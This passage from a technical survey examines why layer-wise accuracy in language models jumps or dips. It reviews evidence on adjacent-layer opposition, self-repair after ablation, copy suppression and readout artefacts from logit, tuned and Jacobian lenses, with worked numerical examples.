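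The second null model therefore uses real contributions, but pairs layer i at one token with layer i+1 at a different token. The mean cosine is −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean and −0.2 about six. This comparison also indicates that the opposition depends on the particular token. If layer i+1 always wrote the same vector, and that vector happened to oppose what layer i usually writes, mismatched tokens would show opposition too, but they show almost none. Neither null model shows that one layer causes the other's response, since both layers read nearly the same stream.

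Five of the seven families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) have the pattern, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't. Patrawala and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly blanks parts of a network, because GPT-2 and Phi-3 both include it after their attention and MLP parts. Only two families lack the pattern, so this is a guess. In the example from nostalgebraist's post, the logit lens showed GPT-2 predicting the second "plasma" only in very late layers. If that was a real jump, jumps can happen without opposition between neighbouring layers.

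Models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then spread and grew stronger. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in the same way. The usual penalty on large weights should work against one layer writing something that the next layer removes, so the growth suggests that the pattern is either useful or hard to avoid, though Patrawala and colleagues leave open which.

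They then counted each token's reversals, meaning adjacent pairs with a cosine below −0.1. This threshold lies near the trough between two clusters of cosines, one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1. In 79,000 tokens of essays, memos and reports from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 adjacent pairs, a line break averaged 12.4 reversals and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more reversals than ordinary English words, and the marker that opens a text had none. The count also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

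Patrawala and colleagues think that reversals are more common where a token's meaning depends on context. A digit's meaning depends on the number it belongs to, and the first token of a text has no context. But "Jul" and "Today" each occur exactly 100 times in the 100 texts, with the same number of reversals every time, which suggests that they belong to a fixed header in front of each text. This header may explain some of the token ranking. The two tokens would then have little context before them, yet they have some of the highest reversal counts.

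### Does one layer respond to the other?

To test for a direct response, Patrawala and colleagues scaled layer i's contribution, c(i), up or down and measured the cosine between the original c(i) and the new output of layer i+1. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened. The relation was nearly linear in every layer where opposition occurs, though it flattened at much larger amplifications. When they removed the contribution, the cosine became positive, especially in early layers, meaning that the next layer now wrote in the direction it had previously opposed.

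This last result looks like a layer noticing a loss and making it good, but a fixed rule can produce it. Suppose that layer i writes 10 units in some direction and that layer i+1 always responds along the same direction with

response = 3 − 0.5 × (units written by layer i)

In an invented example, layer i normally outputs 10 and layer i+1 responds with −2, undoing 20% of it. If layer i's output doubles, the response is −7. If the output disappears, the response is +3. Opposition and compensation here both come from the same linear function of layer i's output, so layer i+1 can produce either without detecting whether anything has gone wrong.

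The experiment makes it unlikely that the opposition comes only from something both layers share, but it doesn't show what the next layer acts on. That layer receives only the running total, so Patrawala and colleagues think it more likely removes certain kinds of content, whichever layer wrote them, and leaves others alone.

To look for these kinds of content, they used the Jacobian of layer i+1, the matrix J that predicts how the layer's contribution changes when its input changes by a small vector Δ:

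change in c(i+1) ≈ J · Δ

They averaged J with its transpose, which yields a set of mutually perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number λ (its eigenvalue). For every extra unit that enters along one of these directions, the layer adds λ units along it, so 1 + λ units leave. If layer i writes 10 units along a direction with λ = −1, the next layer cancels all of them. With λ = 0.5 it adds 5 more, making 15, and with λ = 0 it leaves the 10 unchanged.

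In 50 cases of opposition, Patrawala and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the fifty directions in which layer i had written most. One group lay near −1 and another near 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, there was a single peak at 0. So when there is opposition, the next layer appears to cancel some of the content completely and strengthen some of the rest, rather than shrink everything by a fifth. For example, if 40% of the squared length of c(i) lies in directions with λ = −1, another 40% in directions with λ = 0.5 and the rest at 0, the net response along c(i) is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. The average cosine can therefore be modest even when the next layer completely removes some of the content.

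However, the Jacobian describes only small changes. Its error is about 5% for changes up to a tenth the size of c(i), and full cancellation is an extrapolation beyond that range. The fifty directions also account for only a little over 15% of the variance in what layer i wrote. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative, which may mean that the layer damps most additions to its input, whatever they contain.

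Patrawala and colleagues considered a rival explanation based on normalisation, but two results count against it. Most of these models rescale the stream before each attention and MLP part reads it, which removes information about the stream's length. A layer might therefore write more than needed so that its output has an effect whatever that length is, and the next layer might trim the excess. Trimming should shrink the whole contribution evenly, but the eigenvalues suggest that some directions shrink more than others. The opposition also persists in Gemma 2, which normalises each part's input and output, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output.

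### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after its attention part has gathered more context, removes the ones that don't fit. They call this propose-and-reject. Their example is the token "202" in "1,808,202". Layer i might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at that token. Layer i+1 then uses the earlier digits to remove "hundred" and "thousand", leaving "million".

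The idea connects the selective cancellation, the higher counts on digits and punctuation, and the different roles of the MLP and attention parts of a layer. Most of the opposition comes from MLP parts, which oppose both the attention and the MLP outputs before them, while attention parts tend to reinforce one another. The idea could also explain why feature descriptions are often poor. In earlier work on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's states into interpretable features, a language model rated more than half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Some of them might be contributions that the next layer was about to cancel, though feature descriptions can be vague for many other reasons.

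Patrawala and colleagues presented propose-and-reject as a hypothesis at NeurIPS 2025. In the 2026 revision, they call it a conceptual framework and say they did not test it. The "202" example is an illustration, since they did not decode "hundred" and "thousand" from layer i and then see them disappear.

This view is even less clearly linked to accuracy curves. The jump in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 of 32 falls in the part of the network where neighbouring layers oppose each other. But each token in that model undergoes roughly 8 to 12 reversals at different depths, and accuracy doesn't jump that many times. If rejecting candidates causes the jump, something must distinguish the rejection at layer 15 from the others.

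### Self-repair

The older support for the correction view began with an unexpected result from ablation, which means removing a component from the model. A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit without passing through later components. Removing the component should lower the logit by at least that amount, since later components may also have relied on it. Often the logit falls by less. If a component has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later components have made up the other 0.3.

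In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, replacing the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. In their examples, an attention layer a little further on then raised the answer's score more than it normally does. Later layers made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The model had been trained without dropout, which researchers had earlier thought caused this kind of compensation because it trains a network to work with parts missing.

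McGrath and colleagues found a second source of compensation in the late MLPs. In undamaged runs these lower the score of the model's top token, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the token is missing. A toy model shows why ablation alone can't separate the two sources. Let an early component write 5 towards an answer:

| | Later component, intact run | Output | Later component, after ablation | Output |
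|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 5 | +5 | 5 |

Deleting the early component leaves the output unchanged in both rows. But the erasing component counteracts the early one in every run, while the repairing component acts only after the model is damaged.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary training text. They ablated single attention heads in several model families and found it in many of the later layers, but it was partial and erratic. Ablating the same head could remove almost none of its effect on one token and all of it on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

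They also traced part of the repair, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation step, which divides the stream by a factor S that grows with its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the step divides by a smaller factor S′ and every remaining contribution counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

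Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. That is less than half of the lost direct effect, even though no component changed its behaviour. The smaller drop therefore isn't evidence for the correction view.

Rushing and Nanda attribute some of the rest to small sets of MLP neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally erase an earlier component's output, and they erase less when that component is removed. Rushing and Nanda also speculate about iterative inference, the hypothesis that each layer nudges the current prediction towards a better one. A later layer would then respond to any remaining error, including error introduced by a researcher.

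Copy suppression is the most specific mechanism in this group. McDougall and colleagues described it in 2023 in an attention head of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers have started to predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. Without the signal from earlier heads, it no longer singles out the predicted word. Copy suppression nearly meets the definition of a correction, because the update depends on particular content and opposes it. But the definition also requires that content to be wrong, and copy suppression acts on correct predictions too.

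### Compensation that was there all along

Two studies from late 2026 explain much of self-repair without assuming that the model reacts to damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a graded dose λ instead of deleting them. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it takes on the opposite version of the statement, and at λ = 0 it is midway between the two. At each dose, they measured how much each neuron or direction in a list of others contributed to the right verdict.

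A component that switches on only when the signal fails would stay flat and then rise. Most of the contributions followed a straight line instead:

contribution = own + γ × λ

For example, with own = 1 and γ = −3, a component contributes −2 in a normal run, +1 at the midpoint and +4 when the core neuron carries the wrong signal. The slope γ exists before any intervention, but a researcher who only deletes the core neuron sees the component switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and calls this repair.

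Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 passed the core signal on. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models. The proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere, because the researchers had picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words to do with truth. These results come from one kind of question at one position, but on a different task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the intervention was different, and swapping a neuron's value for its opposite need not shorten the stream.

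Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into its parts in a task that requires a name from earlier in the sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers removed the heads that retrieve the name and accounted for the result as

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

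The deficit is the direct effect that was removed. Release is the amount by which copy-suppression heads ease off, backup is the net change in all other components, and the last term is the rescaling from normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair: 0.32 from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from normalisation. In the undamaged model, the copy-suppression heads had been suppressing "Mary", the right answer.

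Larger Pythia models recovered less. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the smallest model tested (410 million parameters) recovered slightly more than the full amount, while the largest (12 billion) still lost 0.38. Larger models had less suppression to release, about 5% of the correct name's final lead compared with 25% in the smallest. Backup also restored less, but it still had an effect at 12 billion parameters, where holding selected backup heads at their normal output increased the harm by another 0.3 logits.

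The same study also found support for a form of correction in undamaged runs. Under the logit lens, the right name's lead in the four smaller Pythia models rose above its final value mid-network and then fell back. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that copy suppression develops to reduce this overshoot. Copy suppression and the overshoot broadly rose and fell together across training checkpoints, but the size of the overshoot depends on the readout, and nobody manipulated it. If they are right, the late layers correct excess confidence. The models preferred the right name on at least 99% of prompts, so reducing its lead doesn't turn wrong answers into right ones. The two largest models had no overshoot.

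### Corrupted inputs and flipped bits

Models also recover when the input is damaged rather than a component. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then blanked or replaced some of the numbers. The models often continued the damaged sequences correctly. To find where the damage mattered, they patched states from the clean run into the damaged one. At the first layer of the larger model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. By layers 3 and 4, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from the position that makes the prediction. Five pretrained language models showed a similar shift on reading and reasoning questions.

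The model may never have repaired the damaged number. A few intact terms are enough to continue an arithmetic sequence, so the model could work out the answer from the clean positions and leave the wrong number in place. These small transformers also had attention but no MLPs, which do most of the opposing in Patrawala and colleagues' models. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

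*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) studies hardware faults, in which a stray particle or a failing chip flips a single bit. In one experiment, the researchers flipped a bit in an intermediate value at each layer in turn, just as the model was about to answer. Faults in the last three or four layers did the most harm. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with a fault in any of its first 29 layers, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with a fault in any of the last three. Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers have a natural self-correction effect, and that faults near the end leave too few layers for it to work.

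The scores support this conclusion less than they seem to. The model scored 85.20% without faults, so an early fault lowered the score by 3 to 4 points and a late one by about 5. Most of the damage remained however many layers followed. The extra 1 or 2 points lost after a late fault may also have other causes. An error from an early layer becomes a smaller part of the stream as later layers add to the stream, even if none of them cancels the error. The fault also affected only the last position of the prompt. After an early fault, attention in the later layers could read the question again from intact positions, just as the model could still answer an exam question after an early patch from the sentiment task. The staged view also predicts this recovery. Phi is one of the two families without opposition between neighbouring layers, so whatever protects it from early faults is probably not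 the mechanism that Patrawala and colleagues found.

### Was the removed content wrong?

The view that later layers correct earlier ones depends on two inferences, and neither is secure. The first is that when a later layer opposes an earlier one, the earlier one was wrong. But a layer can also remove content that is no longer needed. In the earlier example of a country and its capital, the model can remove "France" once the next layer has used it to find "Paris", even though "France" was never a mistake.

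Patrawala and colleagues reply that the reversal comes almost entirely in the very next layer, so at most one layer can use what was written. If layers were only removing used content or making room, any later layer could do it, after several others had used the content. The timing counts against general cleanup, but it doesn't rule out the removal of content that only one layer uses, which describes "France" fairly well.

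The second inference is that because a model can recover from damage, its later layers also correct earlier ones in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues point out that such ablations never occur when the model runs normally, which makes the ability look like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, so a model with spare capacity learns better. On that account, self-repair is a by-product of training and plays no role in answering a question. The same objection applies to the finding that models' predictions mostly stay the same when a layer is deleted.

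Late MLPs, copy suppression and counterweights all oppose earlier components in undamaged runs, as defenders of the correction view can point out, but the content these mechanisms oppose is mostly right. Copy suppression lowers the score of "Mary", the correct answer. Late MLPs lower the score of the model's preferred token on factual prompts that it can usually complete. Ahmad and colleagues kept only statements that the model judged correctly, and the counterweights they found opposed the correct verdict.

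A better reply is that damping can correct mistakes without detecting them. Suppose a wrong candidate has 6 points from one strong source, and the right answer has 4 points from several weak ones. If later layers halve any single strong signal, the wrong candidate drops to 3 and the right answer wins. The counterweights would do this when the core neuron carries the wrong signal, because the same negative slope would then push towards the right answer. But if the strong source had supported the right answer, halving its signal would have caused an error. Damping therefore helps overall only if strong, isolated signals are wrong more often than the rest of the evidence.

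To distinguish correction from damping, researchers would need errors that the model makes by itself, such as the wrong-dip, a mid-network preference for a wrong answer. They could remove from the input to layer i+1 a wrong candidate that layer i has raised, and on other questions remove a right candidate of equal strength. If the opposing part of c(i+1) falls much more when the wrong candidate is removed, the layer is correcting a mistake, whereas an equal fall in both cases means it is damping strong signals.

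## The view that jumps and dips come from the readout

On the readout view, accuracy jumps and dips mainly because of the method used to turn a layer's state into an answer. A model may keep the same information about an answer across several layers but change its format or position. The measured accuracy will then rise or fall if the readout handles only one format.

In an invented example, the right answer leads its closest rival by 4 points after each of three layers, but the model stores this lead along a different direction after each one. The logit lens measures only the part of the lead along the output direction, which is the lead multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The lens also adds 1.5 points to the rival's score on every question.

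| After layer | Lead in the state | Cosine with output direction | Lead under the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 − 1.5 = +2.1 |

The lens gets the question right, then wrong, then right, although the lead in the state never changes.

### Directions that drift with depth

Belrose and colleagues found a severe mismatch of this kind in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers. They gave it part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. The logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced sensible predictions from earlier states. A logit-lens accuracy curve for this passage would stay near zero for about two-thirds of the network, regardless of what the model had computed by then. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the logit lens's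 top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

The logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large sample and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the same gap between the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models is only 0.0068 bits. A bias of 4 to 5 bits could favour the same wrong answer on many questions. Accuracy would then jump where the bias fades, which in GPT-Neo is at the very end of the network.

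Their measurements on Pythia 12B suggest a limit to this explanation. Apart from two dimensions with extreme values that appear at layer 4, the states drift smoothly with depth. A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with little loss. Smooth drift can explain a gradual or late rise in accuracy under the logit lens better than it can explain a gain of 39 points at a single layer in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. The format of Llama's states may change more abruptly than that of Pythia's, though, so each model has to be checked separately.

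Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the logit lens with trained lenses of the tuned type in eight newer models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. In the two largest, both 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens ranked the model's final token first at about 20% of positions after the first layer, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. The logit lens rarely found that token until the last phase of processing, which covers about a fifth of the layers on average. In that phase, the layers write the winning token in a form that matches the unembedding matrix. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the predictive information is present from the start but misaligned with the output. If so, a late jump under the logit lens may only show where that information becomes aligned.

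The two lenses can support opposite descriptions of the same layers. Gupta and colleagues found that the early guesses were mostly very common words under the tuned lens but mostly rare ones under the logit lens. They attribute the rare words to the logit lens failing to decode early states, since a more or less arbitrary pick from the vocabulary will usually be a rare token. The choice of lens matters less on other questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and got much the same results as with the logit lens. This was an exploratory check with a single training run.

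### When the readout supplies the answer

A trained lens can beat the logit lens without extracting more information from the state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from its constant vector b(i). Without that vector, its readouts were almost identical to the logit lens's. A constant can raise the scores of tokens that are likely in general, but it contains no information about the specific text being processed.

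Always guessing "the" can't fully explain the 20% accuracy that Lombardo and colleagues found, because "the" makes up only 4–5% of Wikipedia tokens and a lens that always guessed it would probably score much lower. But the state after the first layer contains the current word, and a trained lens can learn which words tend to follow it. The lens could predict "States" after "United" even if the model had not yet started predicting the next word.

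The same problem affects probes, and it grows with their capacity, meaning the range of rules they are able to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the random-label control for this reason. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the states of ELMo, a language model older than most transformers. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, which the word kept wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Subtracting the control accuracy gives the probe's selectivity:

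| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate on real tags, but it is so good at memorising that we can learn little about ELMo from its score. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise. If so, the small fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the second layer represents grammar less well.

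Control tasks have their own weakness, because a high control score doesn't come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the state can still be useful for the control task even though the labels are random. A state that identifies the word helps any probe look up that word's random tag.

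A random-label control also has to match whatever the probe could exploit. A probe can memorise random tags for words in training and reuse them in the test because words recur, but exam questions usually don't. If every question gets its own random letter, any probe will score about 25% on new questions, so even a probe that relies on a shallow cue, such as the length of the options, will appear to pass the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses better-matched controls. Its probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce a right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels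 within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had picked up more than position.

### The dispute over the J-lens

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on the model's own output because this gives it no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. It can still learn to anticipate what later layers will do. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to avoid this. For each layer they calculate how a small change in the state would alter the final state, at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J(i), which takes the place of the trained translator:

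JLens(x(i)) = W · Norm( J(i)·x(i) )

If J(i) leaves its input unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues tried the three lenses on a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The J-lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens produced word fragments in the lower 58% of the network, and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens produced "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" was never its top result.

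Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens picks up early what kind of word is coming and outputs the most likely word of that kind. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, argues similarly that a lens fitted by regression picks up whatever in the final layer usually accompanies the current content, including things the model hasn't computed yet. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change to the state, which leaves the later layers little room for further processing, so it stays closer to what the state holds now. An accuracy curve based on the tuned lens could therefore rise too early on questions with predictable answers and hide a real jump.

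This does not make the J-lens better for accuracy curves, because through most of the network it was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't count this as a defect. They built the J-lens to find the concepts a model is working with rather than to study when the final answer appears, and on multi-step questions, removing the directions it finds changed the output about twice as much as removing those found by the other lenses.

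The dispute is mainly about the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens readouts mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, and concluded that coherent content of this kind emerges only after an initial band of layers. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes at least part of this noise to the J-lens. Its modified lens treats some terms in the Jacobian calculation as constants so that errors don't build up over many layers. At the word "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the modified lens gives "basketball" at layer 4, and the J-lens at layer 20. At the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country it comes from, the modified lens gives "Japan" at layer 2, and the J-lens at layer 14.

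On nearly all models, removing the directions the new lens found reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. This is fairly good evidence that the J-lens missed some early content, and that the new lens wasn't just picking up correlations, though the test used only 30 questions and the smallest models showed no improvement in readout. Averaging may also cause errors, because the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore sorts states into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each. The main lesson for jumps is that changing only the lens moved the depth at which a concept first appears by 12 to 16 layers. Even so, "basketball" at the name "Jordan" is a fact the model has recalled about the person and still has to bring to the position where it answers.

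### A shared default answer

A model can also lean towards the same answer on every question. For example, Gupta and colleagues found a bias towards A on MMLU in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B. In the same model, "positive" ranked ahead of "negative" on average on the sentiment task until the last layer. GPT2-XL, a smaller model, had extreme biases.

If a four-option test is balanced, each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions. A readout that always gives A is right on all of those where A is correct and wrong on all the others:

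accuracy = ¼ × 100% + ¾ × 0% = 25%

A readout that always picks A scores 50% on a balanced two-option test and 25% on a balanced four-option test. Defaulting to A on only some questions can also cause a dip. Suppose the hidden state would support 50% accuracy on the four-option test, but the readout defaults to A on a random 40% of the questions. Accuracy on those questions falls to 25%, so total accuracy is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%. This matches the fall from 50% to 40% in the invented curve, and accuracy would recover as soon as the readout stopped defaulting to A. On a test where A is correct too often, the same default could raise accuracy.

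The model can keep all its information about individual questions when this happens. If C leads A by 1.5 points on one question and the default adds 2 points to A, the readout picks A by half a point. Subtracting each letter's average score over a balanced set of questions would restore C. A researcher can test for a default by making this correction, or by plotting accuracy separately for questions whose answer is A, B, C and D. When the default strongly favours A, accuracy rises on questions whose answer is A and falls on the others.

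Gupta and colleagues report average ranks, so their results don't show how much the bias toward "A" lowered accuracy. The bias may also come partly from the lens, because "A" is a common English word and a lens trained on ordinary text could rank it higher for that reason. If the bias is in the hidden state itself, later layers have to offset it before the model can answer C, and the readout view then overlaps with the correction view.

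### Late layers and the next token

Accuracy can fall near the end of the network because the readout tests for information that the model no longer needs. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's states as embeddings for 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective, which for most of these models is to predict the next token.

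Gurnee and colleagues observed this change directly when they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" over a range of layers, but in the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. A probe for the fruit might well do worse in those final layers, even though the model was copying the sentence correctly.

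This explains a late decline in a probe's accuracy better than it explains a dip in the accuracy of the model's answers. On a multiple-choice question, the answer letter is the next token, so specialising in the next token should make the letter easier to read out. A late decline also isn't a dip, because accuracy doesn't recover afterwards. Skean and colleagues found a mid-network peak, while Rizwan and colleagues found a mid-network valley in some embedding tasks. The choice of tasks could account for part of the difference, since Skean and colleagues' set includes clustering and reranking, where Rizwan and colleagues found no valley.

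### Can a later layer hold more information?

A theorem seems to favour the readout view. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it as follows, where X is some data, Y is what one wants to know, t is any function and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I( t(X) ; Y ) ≤ I( X ; Y )

By the data-processing inequality, a later layer of a transformer can't hold more information about the input or the answer than an earlier one, when the states at all token positions are taken together. For example, the best possible decoder for the states after layer 12 can also be used on the states after layer 11 by running layer 12 first, with exactly the same accuracy. A rise in the accuracy curve must therefore mean that information has moved to the position being read or has become easier to read.

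A jump can come largely from information moving between positions. If every prompt ends with "Answer:", the last position starts with the same token for every question, so it holds no information about the right option until attention brings it in from earlier positions. The amount of information at the last position then rises from none to enough for an answer, although the total over all positions doesn't increase.

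In theory, the total information about the right answer does not fall during a dip either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard random initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they could reconstruct the exact prompt from a layer's states at all positions. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so rounding can break the result in practice. Where it holds, the states during a dip still determine the prompt and therefore the right answer.

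### Why a change of format can be real work

The strong form of the readout view, in which the answer was present all along and jumps are artefacts, relies on a standard by which the answer was also present in the prompt, before the model had done anything. The ideal decoder in the argument may use any amount of computation and any knowledge stored in the model's weights, so it can get "Paris" from a question about the capital of France by supplying that fact itself.

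Xu and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the reader. They fix a class of allowed predictors, V, and define usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that the best predictor in V gets from X:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest average prediction error, measured in log probability, that any predictor in V can reach. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can create usable information. For example, someone with unlimited computing power can learn as much from an encrypted message as from its decrypted text, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted text.

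Each layer of a transformer is a limited reader too. Its attention and MLP parts begin by multiplying the normalised stream by fixed matrices, and the output step does little else. A small example shows the difference between relabelling and computing. Suppose a yes-or-no answer is the product of two features, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Layer 12 might do any of three things:

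| What layer 12 does | Logit lens | Linear probe | Information over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a finished answer to the output direction | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% | Unchanged |
| Multiplies a and b | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% | Unchanged |
| Brings a finished answer from another position | 50% → 100% | 50% → 100% | Unchanged |

A better readout at the same position removes only the first jump. In the second case, a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations of a and b right while they are stored separately, so layer 12 produces an answer that the output step could not reliably get on its own. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to multiply a and b itself, which would wrongly make this jump look like an artefact too. In the third case, a probe at the other position would find the answer before layer 12 runs.

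Even moving an answer to the output direction can be necessary, because the model has no tuned lens and its unembedding matrix is fixed. To test whether layer 12 did anything beyond changing the format, a researcher could replace it with a single linear map, trained to reproduce its output, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the final answers stay right, layer 12 mostly changed the format of the state for these questions. If they get worse, it either computed something that no linear map can compute or brought in information from other positions, and patching those positions would help show which.

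## Counting the answers each layer fixes and breaks

When accuracy rises by 30 points at a layer, the layer may have changed 30% of the answers from wrong to right and left the rest unchanged, or it may have changed 40% from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The results used to draw the accuracy curve show which happened, because they record whether the readout got each question right after each layer.

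Let A(l) be the share of questions that the readout gets right after layer l. The break rate b of the next layer is the share of those right answers that it turns wrong, and its fix rate f is the share of wrong answers that it turns right. Then

A(l+1) = A(l) − b·A(l) + f·(1 − A(l))

This is true by definition, but it sets a minimum on how many wrong answers a layer must fix to produce a given jump. Accuracy rises from 32% to 71% at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the layer has to fix at least 57% of the wrong answers, even if it breaks none of the right ones. If it breaks half of the right ones, it has to fix 81% of the wrong ones.

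The equation also shows that accuracy rises only when A(l) is below f/(f + b). A layer that fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones raises accuracy that starts below 75% and lowers accuracy that starts above 75%. The same layer could therefore raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one, even if it fixes and breaks answers at the same rates on both.

### Two histories of one curve

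Suppose the invented curve of 50%, 40% and 70% comes from 1,000 questions. Here are two of the many ways it could arise:

| | Right after layer 10 | Layer 11 | Right after layer 11 | Layer 12 | Right after layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low turnover | 500 | breaks 100, fixes 0 | 400 | breaks 0, fixes 300 | 700 |
| High turnover | 500 | breaks 300, fixes 200 | 400 | breaks 100, fixes 400 | 700 |

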